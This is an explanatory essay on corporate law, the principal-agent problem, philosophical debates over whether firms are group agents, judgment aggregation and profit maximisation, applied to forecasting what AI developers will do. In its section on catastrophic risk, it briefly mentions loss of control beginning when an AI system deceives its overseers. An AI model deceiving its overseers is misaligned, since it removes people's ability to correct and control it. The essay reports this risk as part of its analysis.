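# Firms as agents: how companies plan, compete and respond to regulation, and what this means for AI risk

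## What is a firm, and why would its behaviour matter for AI risk?

A firm is an organisation that produces goods or services for sale, usually for profit. Economists have long studied how firms set prices, hire people and respond to rivals, and philosophers have used them as a test case for the idea that an organised group can have aims beyond those of its members. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence also study firms, because companies, rather than universities or governments, build the most capable AI systems. Some forecasts of AI's effects on the world are therefore largely forecasts of what a few companies will do.

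### The firm in law

"Firm" is an economist's term, and Gindis (2009), in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, points out that lawyers have no equivalent concept. They deal with sole proprietorships, partnerships, cooperatives and corporations, each of which is a kind of firm. Almost every large firm is a corporation (in Britain, a company), and the form varies little from country to country. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, describe five features that business corporations share across market economies: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management delegated to a board, and ownership by investors.

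A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. It need not be human, and some humans, such as slaves, have not been legal persons. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation can own and sell property, borrow, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. By default it exists forever, though its founding charter can set an end date. If every founder, shareholder and employee died or left, the corporation would still own its buildings and owe its debts.

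A corporation reduces the number of contracts people need in order to work together. If a hundred people each had to make a contract with each of the others, they would need 4,950 contracts, or n(n − 1)/2 for n people. If each signs with the corporation instead, they need only a hundred. The corporation needs assets of its own if its promises are to be worth anything, and the law provides for this with two rules. The company's creditors have first claim on its assets, ahead of any shareholder's personal creditors, and no shareholder can withdraw a portion of those assets at will. A shareholder who wants to leave must find someone to buy the shares, so the capital stays in the company. Ordinary partnerships usually have only the rule about creditors.

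Limited liability, conversely, protects shareholders from having to pay the corporation's debts, so a person who buys $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000. This makes it safer to own small pieces of many companies without watching any of them closely. Armour and colleagues find the case for the rule compelling when the creditor is, say, a bank, which knows about the limit and can charge more interest to compensate. They are much less sure when the company negligently injures people who never had a chance to bargain. The public is in this position in relation to AI developers. Shareholders would collect all of the gain if a risky decision succeeded, but if a system did more damage than the company could pay for, they would lose only their investment and the victims would ordinarily bear whatever losses the company could not cover.

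Shareholders own the corporation in the sense that they elect the board of directors that controls it and have a claim on its profits, both normally in proportion to the shares they hold. (Some legal scholars deny that this amounts to ownership. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, defends the usual view against them.) Shareholders do not run the company. The online textbook Open Casebook explains that the board manages mostly by appointing the chief executive and other senior officers, who act for the company from day to day. The officers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves the larger ones and oversees their work.

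The power to dismiss follows the same line downwards. In Delaware the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director without giving a reason. The chief exception is a board whose members come up for election in different years, where shareholders need a cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors cannot dismiss one another, a rule the state's Court of Chancery reaffirmed in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. They can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive, who has authority over the staff. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders remove a director by an ordinary resolution, whatever the director's contract says. Shareholders in either place do not normally give orders to managers; if they dislike what the managers do, they can change the board. Charters can alter this pattern, for instance by giving some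 shares extra votes or the right to elect particular directors, and several AI developers have unusual arrangements.

Courts interfere little with board decisions. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders, but Delaware judges defer to the business judgement of directors who meet these duties, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*. A shareholder who merely thought that a company had released a product too early or too late would have a weak case.

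The public benefit corporation, a variant of the corporation that matters especially for AI, is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider employees or the public only to the extent that doing so serves the shareholders.

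A recent case shows the difference this makes. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running out of cash when two of its lenders offered a rescue. In return, they wanted the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. Converting the loans would have raised their holding from about 25% to about 85%. A board committee agreed, and other shareholders sued, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The directors of an ordinary corporation would have had to run a process reasonably designed to get the best price. On 29 July 2026, a Delaware judge held that this duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation and dismissed the suit (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). The shareholders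 had complained only about the search for a better price, and had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the other interests.

The ruling lets directors put a public purpose ahead of money but does much less to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the members of the public meant to benefit. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the requirement that directors balance the two. A decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and some sensible person could approve it.

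### Three meanings of "agent"

Writers on firms and writers on AI both use the word "agent" constantly, and they do not mean the same thing by it.

In philosophy, an agent is anything that has goals and a picture of its surroundings and acts on both. People are agents and so, on most accounts, are dogs. In economics, an agent is a person hired to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, as a lawyer is hired to act for her client. Engineers use the term "AI agent" for a kind of software, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as "systems that can plan, reason, and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks". Such a system might search the web, write a program, run it and correct the errors, with a person checking on it occasionally.

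The meanings of "agent" overlap, and a single argument can use two of them. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives are the agents of a company's owners, and so may not spend the owners' money on the executives' own purposes. According to Langlois, he also held that only people can have goals and that a corporation is merely an artificial person. Friedman therefore considered managers agents in the economist's sense but denied that the company is an agent in the philosopher's sense. Legal personhood does not settle whether he was right about the company, because a legal person is a holder of rights and duties and need not have goals. Using "agent" alone for the philosopher's meaning and "AI agent" for the software is least confusing.

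The principal–agent problem takes its name from the economist's meaning of "agent". It is the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interests when you cannot see everything they do. Suppose a driver takes her car to a garage because the brakes squeal, and the mechanic tells her that she needs new discs. She may need them, but the mechanic earns more if she agrees. She went to a mechanic because she cannot tell a worn disc from a sound one, so she cannot check the advice herself. She can get a second opinion or choose a garage that has a good reputation to lose, but these remedies take time or money, and she still cannot judge the brakes for herself.

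Shareholders have the driver's problem on a large scale. Managers know the business far better than shareholders do, and may prefer a bigger company, a safer job or a pet project to a higher return. Armour and colleagues treat most of corporate law as a response to this conflict and two similar ones. One is between shareholders who control a company and those who do not, and the other is between shareholders as a body and the people who have contracts with the company, such as lenders and employees. A company's behaviour may therefore depend on which of these groups has the most power, and a forecast that assumes it will do what its shareholders want can be wrong.

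### AI developers and catastrophic risk

Here, an AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them in the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies also train powerful models, many of which anyone can download. High costs keep the number of developers small. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It also counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own set of rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. As of February 2026, most such measures were still voluntary, though a few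 jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. How well a voluntary safeguard works depends on how the company behaves.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will contribute to the deaths of very many people or to a lasting loss of humanity's power to direct its own affairs. Writers on the subject usually have one of three dangers in mind.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Developers worry most about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to a novice trying to make such a weapon.

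*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research aims published in August 2026, defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This could happen without anyone intending harm. According to the statement, it might begin when an AI system deceives the people overseeing it, when people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, or through a slow shift of economic, cultural and governmental influence towards AI systems. The statement repeats the February report's conclusion that evidence for the relevant capabilities is growing but that they are not yet sufficient for a loss of control.

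The third danger, concentration of power, is that whoever controls the most capable systems could gain more wealth or force than anyone else can check. It fits awkwardly into official lists of risks. Bengio and colleagues, for example, sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and give concentration of power no chapter of its own, though India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions it in his foreword. It is also the danger in which a developer might itself be the threat, because it could hold that power.

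### How firms enter the subject

Firms matter for AI risk most obviously because they decide how AI gets built. People at these firms choose how long to test a model, whether to release it after a worrying result, and how much to spend on safety rather than on more computing power. Competition affects all of these choices. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of how control over AI might be lost, includes an argument with the premise that dangerously powerful AI will get built because of collective action problems, in which each party does better by pressing on although all would do better if all held back. Because this premise is about organisations rather than software, evidence from older industries can help assess it, as can evidence about whether firms are as far-sighted and single-minded as the argument requires.

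Some people compare corporations to misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that differ from those their makers or society intended. People set up a corporation for a purpose, but it may go on pursuing profit in ways that its founders or the public would not have chosen. It also commands more money and labour than any individual and can exist indefinitely. The comparison can be reassuring, since societies have learned over centuries to tax, sue and regulate corporations, but it can also be a warning, since those controls have worked imperfectly. Both readings depend on how closely AI systems resemble corporations, which, unlike AI systems, need human beings to do their work.

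That last difference may shrink, because AI systems may come to make decisions within firms. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, so an AI system cannot sit on the board. But directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, and the text of the statute does not stop an officer from having an AI system write those reports. Below the board, no similar rule requires humans to set prices, screen job applicants or write software. A company could gradually come to rely on AI systems for nearly all its judgement while people still held every official position, without anyone having decided that it should.

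## Is a firm an agent in its own right?

Milton Friedman held that only people can have responsibilities. If only people can have goals as well, "the company wants to launch by spring" is shorthand for what some people in the company want, and a forecaster should study those people. Many philosophers think, however, that a well-organised body of people can be a group agent, an agent distinct from its members, with beliefs and goals that need not match those of any member.

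### Whose decision is it?

The philosopher Peter French made an influential case in 1979 that a firm is an agent in its own right. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes as an organisational flow chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. The chart and rules combine the intentions and acts of many people into a decision of the corporation.

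Suppose an AI developer's rules allow it to release a model once the head of safety has signed a report, the finance department has approved the cost and the chief executive has agreed. After these steps, an engineer types a command that makes the model public. The engineer typed a command, but it is also true that the company released a model. French argued that the company's decision structure justifies the second description. The engineer may have been thinking about something else, and the finance department only about its budget. The reasons for the release lie in the company's policy and procedures, so French ascribed the intention to the company as well. He concluded that a corporation can be a moral person, able to deserve blame.

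However, anyone can draw up a decision structure on paper. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, imagines a chart for an organisation made up of himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets Strudler commit crimes. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the other two have not joined in. A chart matters only if people follow it, and in many companies they partly follow something else, as when a chief executive telephones an engineer and skips three layers of management. French's argument works better if it concerns the structure people actually use. Even then, it explains how an act can count as the company's but does not show that the company has beliefs or goals.

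### Beliefs, goals and prediction

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List divides the philosopher's definition of an agent into three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and the ability to act on the two together. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three. The conditions do not mention a brain or consciousness.

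A supermarket chain plausibly meets them too. It has stock records, sales forecasts and targets, and its staff order more ice cream when the forecast is for hot weather. The records and targets count because they guide what the staff do, so a mission statement that nobody consults is not a goal in this sense.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing for agency by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals, working out what it would sensibly do, and seeing whether it does it. Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way passes. A volcano fails because physics predicts its behaviour much better, but a firm often passes. If a government announces a tax on glass bottles, someone who has never met anybody at a brewery can predict that it will look into cans, just by supposing that it wants profits and knows about the tax.

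For Dennett, being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent. List treats it only as good evidence that the thing meets his three conditions. The difference hardly matters while the predictions keep coming true, but it matters in new circumstances. If something inside a firm really guides its conduct, there is a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

List's main argument that group agents are real has two premises:

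1. Nobody can make sense of how certain organised groups behave without treating them as agents.
2. If nobody can explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, people have a provisional justification for believing that it has the property.

The conclusion is that people have a provisional justification for believing that these groups really are agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists model firms as rational pursuers of profit, and scholars of international relations model states as players in a game, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested calculator better than any human does. He does not extend the premise to every group. Treating the pedestrians in a street as an agent explains nothing, and strikers remain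 individuals acting together. A firm with many internal disputes can still be an agent, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense only if we treat it as one.

The second premise reflects a general attitude to science. Physicists cannot explain some phenomena without gravity, so it is reasonable to believe in gravity until a better theory comes along.

Both premises are open to doubt. Economists who study the principal–agent problem look at conflicts between managers and shareholders inside the firm, and for some purposes this explains more than treating the firm as one agent. The first premise may therefore hold for some firms or kinds of decision and not for others. The second is doubtful because a description can be indispensable just because the truth is too complicated to use. For example, engineers who design pipes treat water as a continuous fluid and could hardly work otherwise,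 yet water consists of molecules. List's word "provisional" allows for this but weakens the conclusion.

### Three directors and one model

A voting puzzle gives a more precise argument that a group's view can differ from its members' views. Legal scholars noticed the puzzle in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can arise wherever a group judges several connected questions.

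Imagine three directors of an AI developer must decide whether to release a model. They agree that the company should release it if and only if it passed its safety tests and the company's controls on its use are adequate. They have read the same reports but drawn different conclusions.

| | Did the model pass its tests? | Are the controls adequate? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
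| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bashir | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each director is consistent. It accepts that the model passed, that the controls are adequate and that these two things are enough for a release, but it rejects the release because only Anna is satisfied with both the tests and the controls. Bashir is satisfied only with the tests, and Clara only with the controls. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because the group must choose between following the majority of its members on every question and being rational as a group.

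A group's views can differ even more from those of its members. List and Pettit describe a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will give it up if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Suppose there are three employees, and each doubts a different one of these points. A two-to-one majority then accepts each point, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

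A group that made a single decision and then dissolved could perhaps tolerate this, but a lasting organisation has to make decisions that fit with its earlier ones. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority vote on that may contradict the earlier two.

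### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting might simply be a poor rule, so List and Pettit considered every possible rule for turning members' judgements into group judgements. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, such as "the model passed its tests" and "the controls are adequate", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. They wanted the group's judgements, like those of each member, to be rational in three respects:

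- **Completeness.** For every proposition at issue, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- **Consistency.** The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure.** If the group's judgements logically imply another proposition at issue, the group accepts that one too.

They also set three conditions on the rule itself:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of judgements that rational members could hold.
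- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgements. If two members swapped all their opinions, the group's judgements would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit proved that no rule meeting these three conditions always produces rational group judgements.

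The example of the three directors shows why. Exactly two directors accept each of three propositions: that the model passed its tests, that the controls are adequate, and that these two claims are not both true. Anonymity means that it cannot matter which two directors accept a proposition, and systematicity means that it cannot matter which proposition they accept. The board must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that the first two are both true, because it has rejected the third. Deductive closure then requires it to accept that the model passed its tests, which it has also rejected.

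This reasoning doesn't depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule or a unanimity rule fails as well. Larger boards with an odd number of directors can split in ways that cause the same problem. On a board with an even number, the problem also arises whenever half the directors accept that both propositions are true and the other half deny it.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, since a group might have good reason to treat some propositions differently from others. List's bibliography *Judgment aggregation* (2008) includes several later theorems that drop the requirement of equal treatment. They still require the group's judgement on each proposition to depend only on members' judgements on it, but they typically apply only where the propositions have richer logical connections. Pauly and van Hees also showed that anonymity can be replaced with the much weaker condition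 that nobody is a dictator.

### How boards escape

Boards do reach decisions, so they must relax at least one of these demands. Which one they relax determines how far a company's view can differ from its members' views.

One solution is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The directors would find that the model passed and that the controls are adequate, so the company would release a model that two of the three think it should not release. The board would give up systematicity, because it would decide the premises by vote and the release by inference. In the electrocution case, the same procedure would commit the company to a sacrifice that every employee opposes, which is the best evidence that a group can have a view of its own.

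Voting on premises has two drawbacks. The members must agree on which propositions are the premises, but one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Members can also gain by voting dishonestly. Bashir thinks the model passed its tests, but he opposes releasing it. If he votes that it failed, he and Clara outvote Anna on the tests and the company does not release the model. Dietrich and List have studied such incentives, according to List's bibliography.

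The board could instead vote only on the release. The proposal would lose by two votes to one, and the company would take no official view of the tests or the controls. This outcome would match what most directors want, but the company would have no agreed reasons to give a regulator or to apply to the next model.

Relaxing anonymity means giving some people more say than others. If Anna's judgements automatically became the company's, it would release the model for her reasons. Its view would then differ from most directors' but not from Anna's. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly rely on an arrangement of this kind, in which the directors have authority to keep the company's judgements coherent whatever the members think, though the shareholders could revolt.

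A board might also relax universal domain by talking until its members' opinions fall into a manageable pattern. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. Majority voting then gives rational results, which match the opinions of the person in the middle. If Clara came to doubt the controls as well as the tests, the line would run Anna, Bashir, Clara. The board would adopt Bashir's opinions (good tests, poor controls, no release), so the company's view would hardly be separate from its directors' views.

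Finally, the board could give up completeness by taking a view only when support is very strong. If there are k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, then requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. The directors face three propositions: that the model passed, that the controls are adequate, and that both are true. Accepting or rejecting each one would take more than two-thirds of the votes, which for three directors means all of them. They are not unanimous on any of the three, so the company would have no view on anything, including the release, even though every director has an opinion on it. List and Pettit warn that most groups under such a rule would get nothing done. Having no view also works against release, because the model stays unreleased in the meantime.

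A board could in principle accept contradictions, or refuse to accept what its own judgements imply, but List and Pettit consider both options unattractive.

The theorem refutes the idea that a company thinks whatever most of its members think, but someone can accept it and still maintain that only people have goals. The number of directors who favour release is not always enough to predict the company's decision. But an observer who knew the voting rule and every director's opinion of the tests and the controls could work out the decision exactly. List accepts that a group's attitudes depend on those of its members. He denies only that the group's attitude on each issue is determined by its members' attitudes on that issue alone.

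### The case against

Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation shapes and carries out their intentions but has none of its own. Fourie regards this as the strongest sustained objection to French. Velasquez later distinguished intrinsic intentions from as-if intentions. A person's intentions are intrinsic because they reside in a conscious mind. People ascribe as-if intentions to other things either by analogy or, as the law often does, by deciding to treat a thing as though it had them. A plumber might find a leak by thinking that water wants to get out, without believing that it literally wants anything. If firms have only as-if intentions, the success of the intentional stance does not show that they are agents.

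List's three conditions suggest an answer. A firm has forecasts and budgets, which its staff consult and which change what they do, while water has no record of where the hole is. This is a real difference, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks goals require consciousness. Other sceptics say that a moral agent must be capable of emotion, and many defenders of corporate agency accept that corporations have none. *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich, 2016) argues instead that corporations are emotional entities.

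In *Summary of Why Corporate Moral Agency Is a Fallacy* (2015), David Rönnegard treats autonomy as the most important condition that a theory of corporate moral agency must meet. A corporation's structure could bear responsibility in its members' place only if the corporation had intentions independent of theirs. A sceptic can deny that voting on premises supplies such intentions, because the directors chose the procedure, could see where it led and could hold another vote tomorrow. If they let the result stand, they are responsible for it, much as people are responsible for what they do with a tool.

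This is persuasive for three people in one room, but less so for a large company whose procedures most of its staff inherited. List holds members responsible for a group's act only to the extent that they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. These shares may add up to less responsibility than the harm seems to call for. His example, taken from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would fill this gap. List concedes that the gap alone does not prove the company responsible, since hurricanes also do great damage without being responsible for it.

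Kirk Ludwig accepts most of what people say about companies but denies that it commits them to an agent beyond the people involved. When a company's lawyers file the right papers, the company counts as filing for bankruptcy. In *Proxy Agency* (2017), Ludwig calls this proxy agency, meaning that one party's act counts as another's. It counts because people accept that it does, much as they accept certain pieces of paper as money. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) explains corporate positions similarly. People collectively accept that a position has a function, and whoever holds the position performs that function partly through their own intentional acts. If this accounts for everything a company does, we don't need a further agent to explain it.

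List would reply that someone can contribute to a group's act without being the agent who performs it. A forecaster has a more practical reason to go beyond Ludwig's account. Even if a complete description of the individuals would leave nothing out, outsiders never have one, and the individuals change. A forecast that the brewery will pursue profit can still hold after its entire board is replaced.

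Strudler is willing to grant that group agents exist, but doubts that a large corporation is one. He asks which people would make it up. At Volkswagen, engineers working under management's direction developed devices that detected an official emissions test and made the cars appear cleaner than they were. If the guilty agent was the management, blaming the company adds nothing to blaming the managers. If it was everyone at Volkswagen, it included electricians and canteen staff who knew nothing about the scheme. Strudler compares the company to a ship that three pirates have seized. If the pirates decide to sail south and one of them turns the wheel while the captive crew scrub the deck, only the pirates have turned the ship.

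Pettit's answer is that employees commit themselves to standing by what the company's spokespeople say. Strudler finds this unrealistic, because an electrician who agrees to do wiring for wages has no reason to promise her support for whatever the executives decide, least of all if it might be a crime. French's theory has a different difficulty because it relies on employment. If Volkswagen dismissed its tree surgeon and then hired his new firm to trim the same trees, the trimming would apparently stop being Volkswagen's act, even though the work was the same.

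The pirate comparison is imperfect, because the crew on deck did nothing to turn the ship, whereas factory workers unwittingly built the cars used to cheat. Strudler is also looking for a bond strong enough to make people share in a wrong, which isn't needed to predict what a company will do. If the electrician does the wiring when her manager asks, the company can carry out its plans whether or not she approves of them.

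Strudler also suggests, more troublingly for forecasters, that a large firm may contain several group agents, such as an accounting group and a research group, each consisting of people who plan and negotiate together. If the researchers at an AI developer want more testing and the sales staff want an early launch, a forecast about what "the company" will do is useful only if something reliably settles which group gets its way.

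Whether a firm is an agent in its own right is still disputed. In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, Tallant and Pouryousefi argue that corporate agents are real. They point out that people speak and behave as if they trust corporations, and that theories of trust generally require the trusted party to be a moral agent. This is fairly weak evidence, since a customer who says she trusts her bank may only be relying on its staff, its record and the law.

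### Prediction and blame

Much of this dispute is about whether a firm can deserve blame, which is a separate question from whether we can predict what it will do by treating it as an agent. Fourie classes the corporation as a conventional example of a legal agent and calls its moral agency contested, but neither classification settles how predictable a firm is.

Assuming that something pursues goals can help people predict its behaviour even if it deserves no blame, and the reverse can also be true. People predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win, but they don't blame it for taking a bishop. The ferry company may have deserved blame, but its failing was sloppiness, and an observer who assumed that it pursued its own goals efficiently would have struggled to foresee the disaster.

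To forecast AI risk, people need to know whether treating a firm as an agent helps predict what it will do. For example, to estimate whether a developer will delay a release after a worrying test, they need to know whether the company has stable goals, whether bad news reaches the people who decide, and whether staff carry out their decisions. They don't need to know whether the company would be guilty if the release went wrong.

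Blame still affects behaviour, since managers who expect courts, customers or their own staff to punish the company have a reason to be careful. But a forecast depends on whether those people will punish it, not whether they would be right to. Strudler wants to end the criminal prosecution of corporations, but he would still allow company funds to be used to pay for managers' wrongdoing. A company that cared only about money would try to avoid a payment of the same size under either system.

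Reformers can also treat a firm as an agent without first deciding how much blame it deserves. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are corporations moral agents* (2015), a discussion of Volkswagen, compares changing a company's decision-making to giving a person therapy. If a corporation breaks the law partly because it always puts beating competitors ahead of its other duties, the authorities might force it to consider environmental effects explicitly. This would work only if they correctly understood how the company makes decisions and what it is trying to achieve.

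The intentional stance does not provide that information. Someone who predicts that the brewery will look into cans has already assumed that it wants profits, and would predict something else if its managers cared most about keeping its traditional bottles.

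## What do firms aim at?

Most economists start by assuming that firms aim to maximize profit. In the textbook account, a brewery keeps brewing as long as the next barrel brings in more money than it costs to make. If the government raises the tax on beer, fewer barrels are profitable, so the brewery makes less and charges more. The brewer's character makes no difference, because anyone with the same costs and customers would do the same.

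By the same reasoning, an AI developer that cared only about profit would keep testing a model for safety until another week of tests cost more in lost sales than it saved in likely lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It would ignore harm to people who could neither sue it nor take their business elsewhere, and any damage beyond what it could afford to pay for.

### The argument from survival

Maximising profit is a hard goal to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one product is sure to earn $1 million, while another is equally likely to earn $5 million or lose $2 million. The risky product earns more on average ($1.5 million). But Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, called it nonsensical to ask which choice maximises profit, because a risky choice has a range of possible profits rather than a single figure. He thought that choosing the higher average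 did not solve the problem, because it ignores the risk. Economists still often use the average, and say that a firm maximises its expected profit.

Managers tend to describe something simpler than maximising profit, such as adding a customary percentage to their costs. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that asking them was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long, and that the theory should be judged by whether firms do what it predicts. An expert billiard player does not work out the geometry of a perfect shot, but an observer can predict his shots by assuming that he does, because he would not be an expert if his shots were very different from perfect ones. Similarly, firms that act much as a profit-maximiser would, through calculation, habit or luck, prosper and grow, while the others lose money until they close or somebody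 rescues them.

Alchian had already described this kind of selection with a story about thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an observer who knows which one can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be on it. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will seem to follow, though no driver has changed course. The same could happen after a rise in wages. Every employer might truthfully say that he had not changed his workforce, but firms that already used less labour would have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the average firm would end up using less labour.

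This is a forecast about a population of firms, and it may not hold for any particular firm. So it is much more useful for studying ten thousand restaurants than five AI developers.

Alchian also claimed less than Friedman did. He argued that to survive, a firm needs only to make some profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals. He compared this to a race, where the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as denying that firms do or can operate as rational profit-maximisers, but accepting that economists can still make useful predictions about them. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's paper, however, mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation, while evolutionary economists value it for reviving their approach.

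### Where the argument fails

When a firm faces little competition, its survival is weak evidence that it maximises profit. It can waste a good deal of money and still make a profit, so its managers have room to pursue other goals.

Competition may also work too slowly. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had stayed ahead through luck alone. A hundred-year-old company may likewise have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started out alongside it. Outside investment slows selection further. A young AI developer can lose billions for years if investors keep funding it, and in the meantime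 its survival depends on their beliefs about its future profits.

Finally, conditions may change faster than firms can learn. Alchian compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of its own rock, but it might have to go down before it can reach the top of the heap. If the rocks are moving, it cannot tell whether it is higher because it chose well or because the ground rose. Managers in this position often copy whoever has recently done well, and Alchian thought that many business customs began this way. The AI industry has few leading firms, heavy outside investment and rapid change, so all three weaknesses apply to it.

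It is also unclear over what period a firm is supposed to maximise profit. Friedman recalled that American cigarette companies made many more cigarettes during the Second World War, even though their costs were rising and their prices were fixed. Under perfect competition, where each firm is too small to affect the price, they would have made fewer. He supposed that each company wanted to protect its brand and market share, partly because a wartime tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost to the government. This may well have been profitable in the long run. But a forecaster who allows for any long-run benefit can call almost any decision profit-seeking after the event, including delaying an AI model or rushing its release.

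### Managers who own part of the firm

Even strong competition would not remove the conflict between managers and shareholders, which is central to Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Gindis, in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, reports that they had set out to put Milton Friedman's case for profit into the language of economics, but Jensen recalled becoming convinced that profit maximisation did not describe how firms behaved. People in a firm look after their own interests, and he thought the chance that this would maximise profit was close to zero.

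The two economists concluded that it is a mistake to ask what a firm's objective is. On their account, a firm is a legal fiction through which many people make contracts. Employees, lenders, suppliers and customers want different things, and the firm's behavior results from their dealings, much as the price of wheat results from dealings between farmers and millers.

Comparing a firm to a wheat market goes too far, because a firm may have a board, a budget and a plan for next year, and a wheat market has none of these. Someone who accepts List's conditions for agency can therefore still call the firm an agent. But when someone says that a company wants something, it is good practice to ask which people in it want that and what they would gain.

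Jensen and Meckling's main example is a manager who owns part of the firm. A founder might want a grander office that would cost her company $100,000 and do nothing for its business, but that she would enjoy as much as $60,000 in cash. While she owns the whole company, she won't buy the office, because she would bear the full cost. If she sells half the shares, it will cost her only $50,000, so she will buy it.

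Investors expect this, so they will value the company at $900,000 and pay $450,000 for half of it. The founder therefore bears the loss herself, and would gladly accept some supervision to avoid it. Suppose independent directors would cost the company $15,000 and stop her from buying the office.

| | Founder keeps all the shares | Sells half, unsupervised | Sells half, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
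| Value of the company | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $985,000 |
| Cash from the sale | $0 | $450,000 | $492,500 |
| Value of the shares she keeps | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | $492,500 |
| Her enjoyment of the office | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Her total | $1,000,000 | $960,000 | $985,000 |

She may still want to sell, for instance to raise cash to expand. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the value lost anyway. Here, agency costs are $100,000 without supervision and $15,000 with it.

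The founder buys the office once her stake falls below 60%, and the temptation grows as the stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling suspected that reduced effort was a bigger problem than luxuries. A manager with a small stake has less reason to take the trouble to find a new line of business or learn a new technology. They also argued that the result holds for firms in competitive markets as well as for monopolies. This fits Alchian's view of survival, since a firm whose rivals also have outside shareholders needs only to keep its agency costs no higher than theirs.

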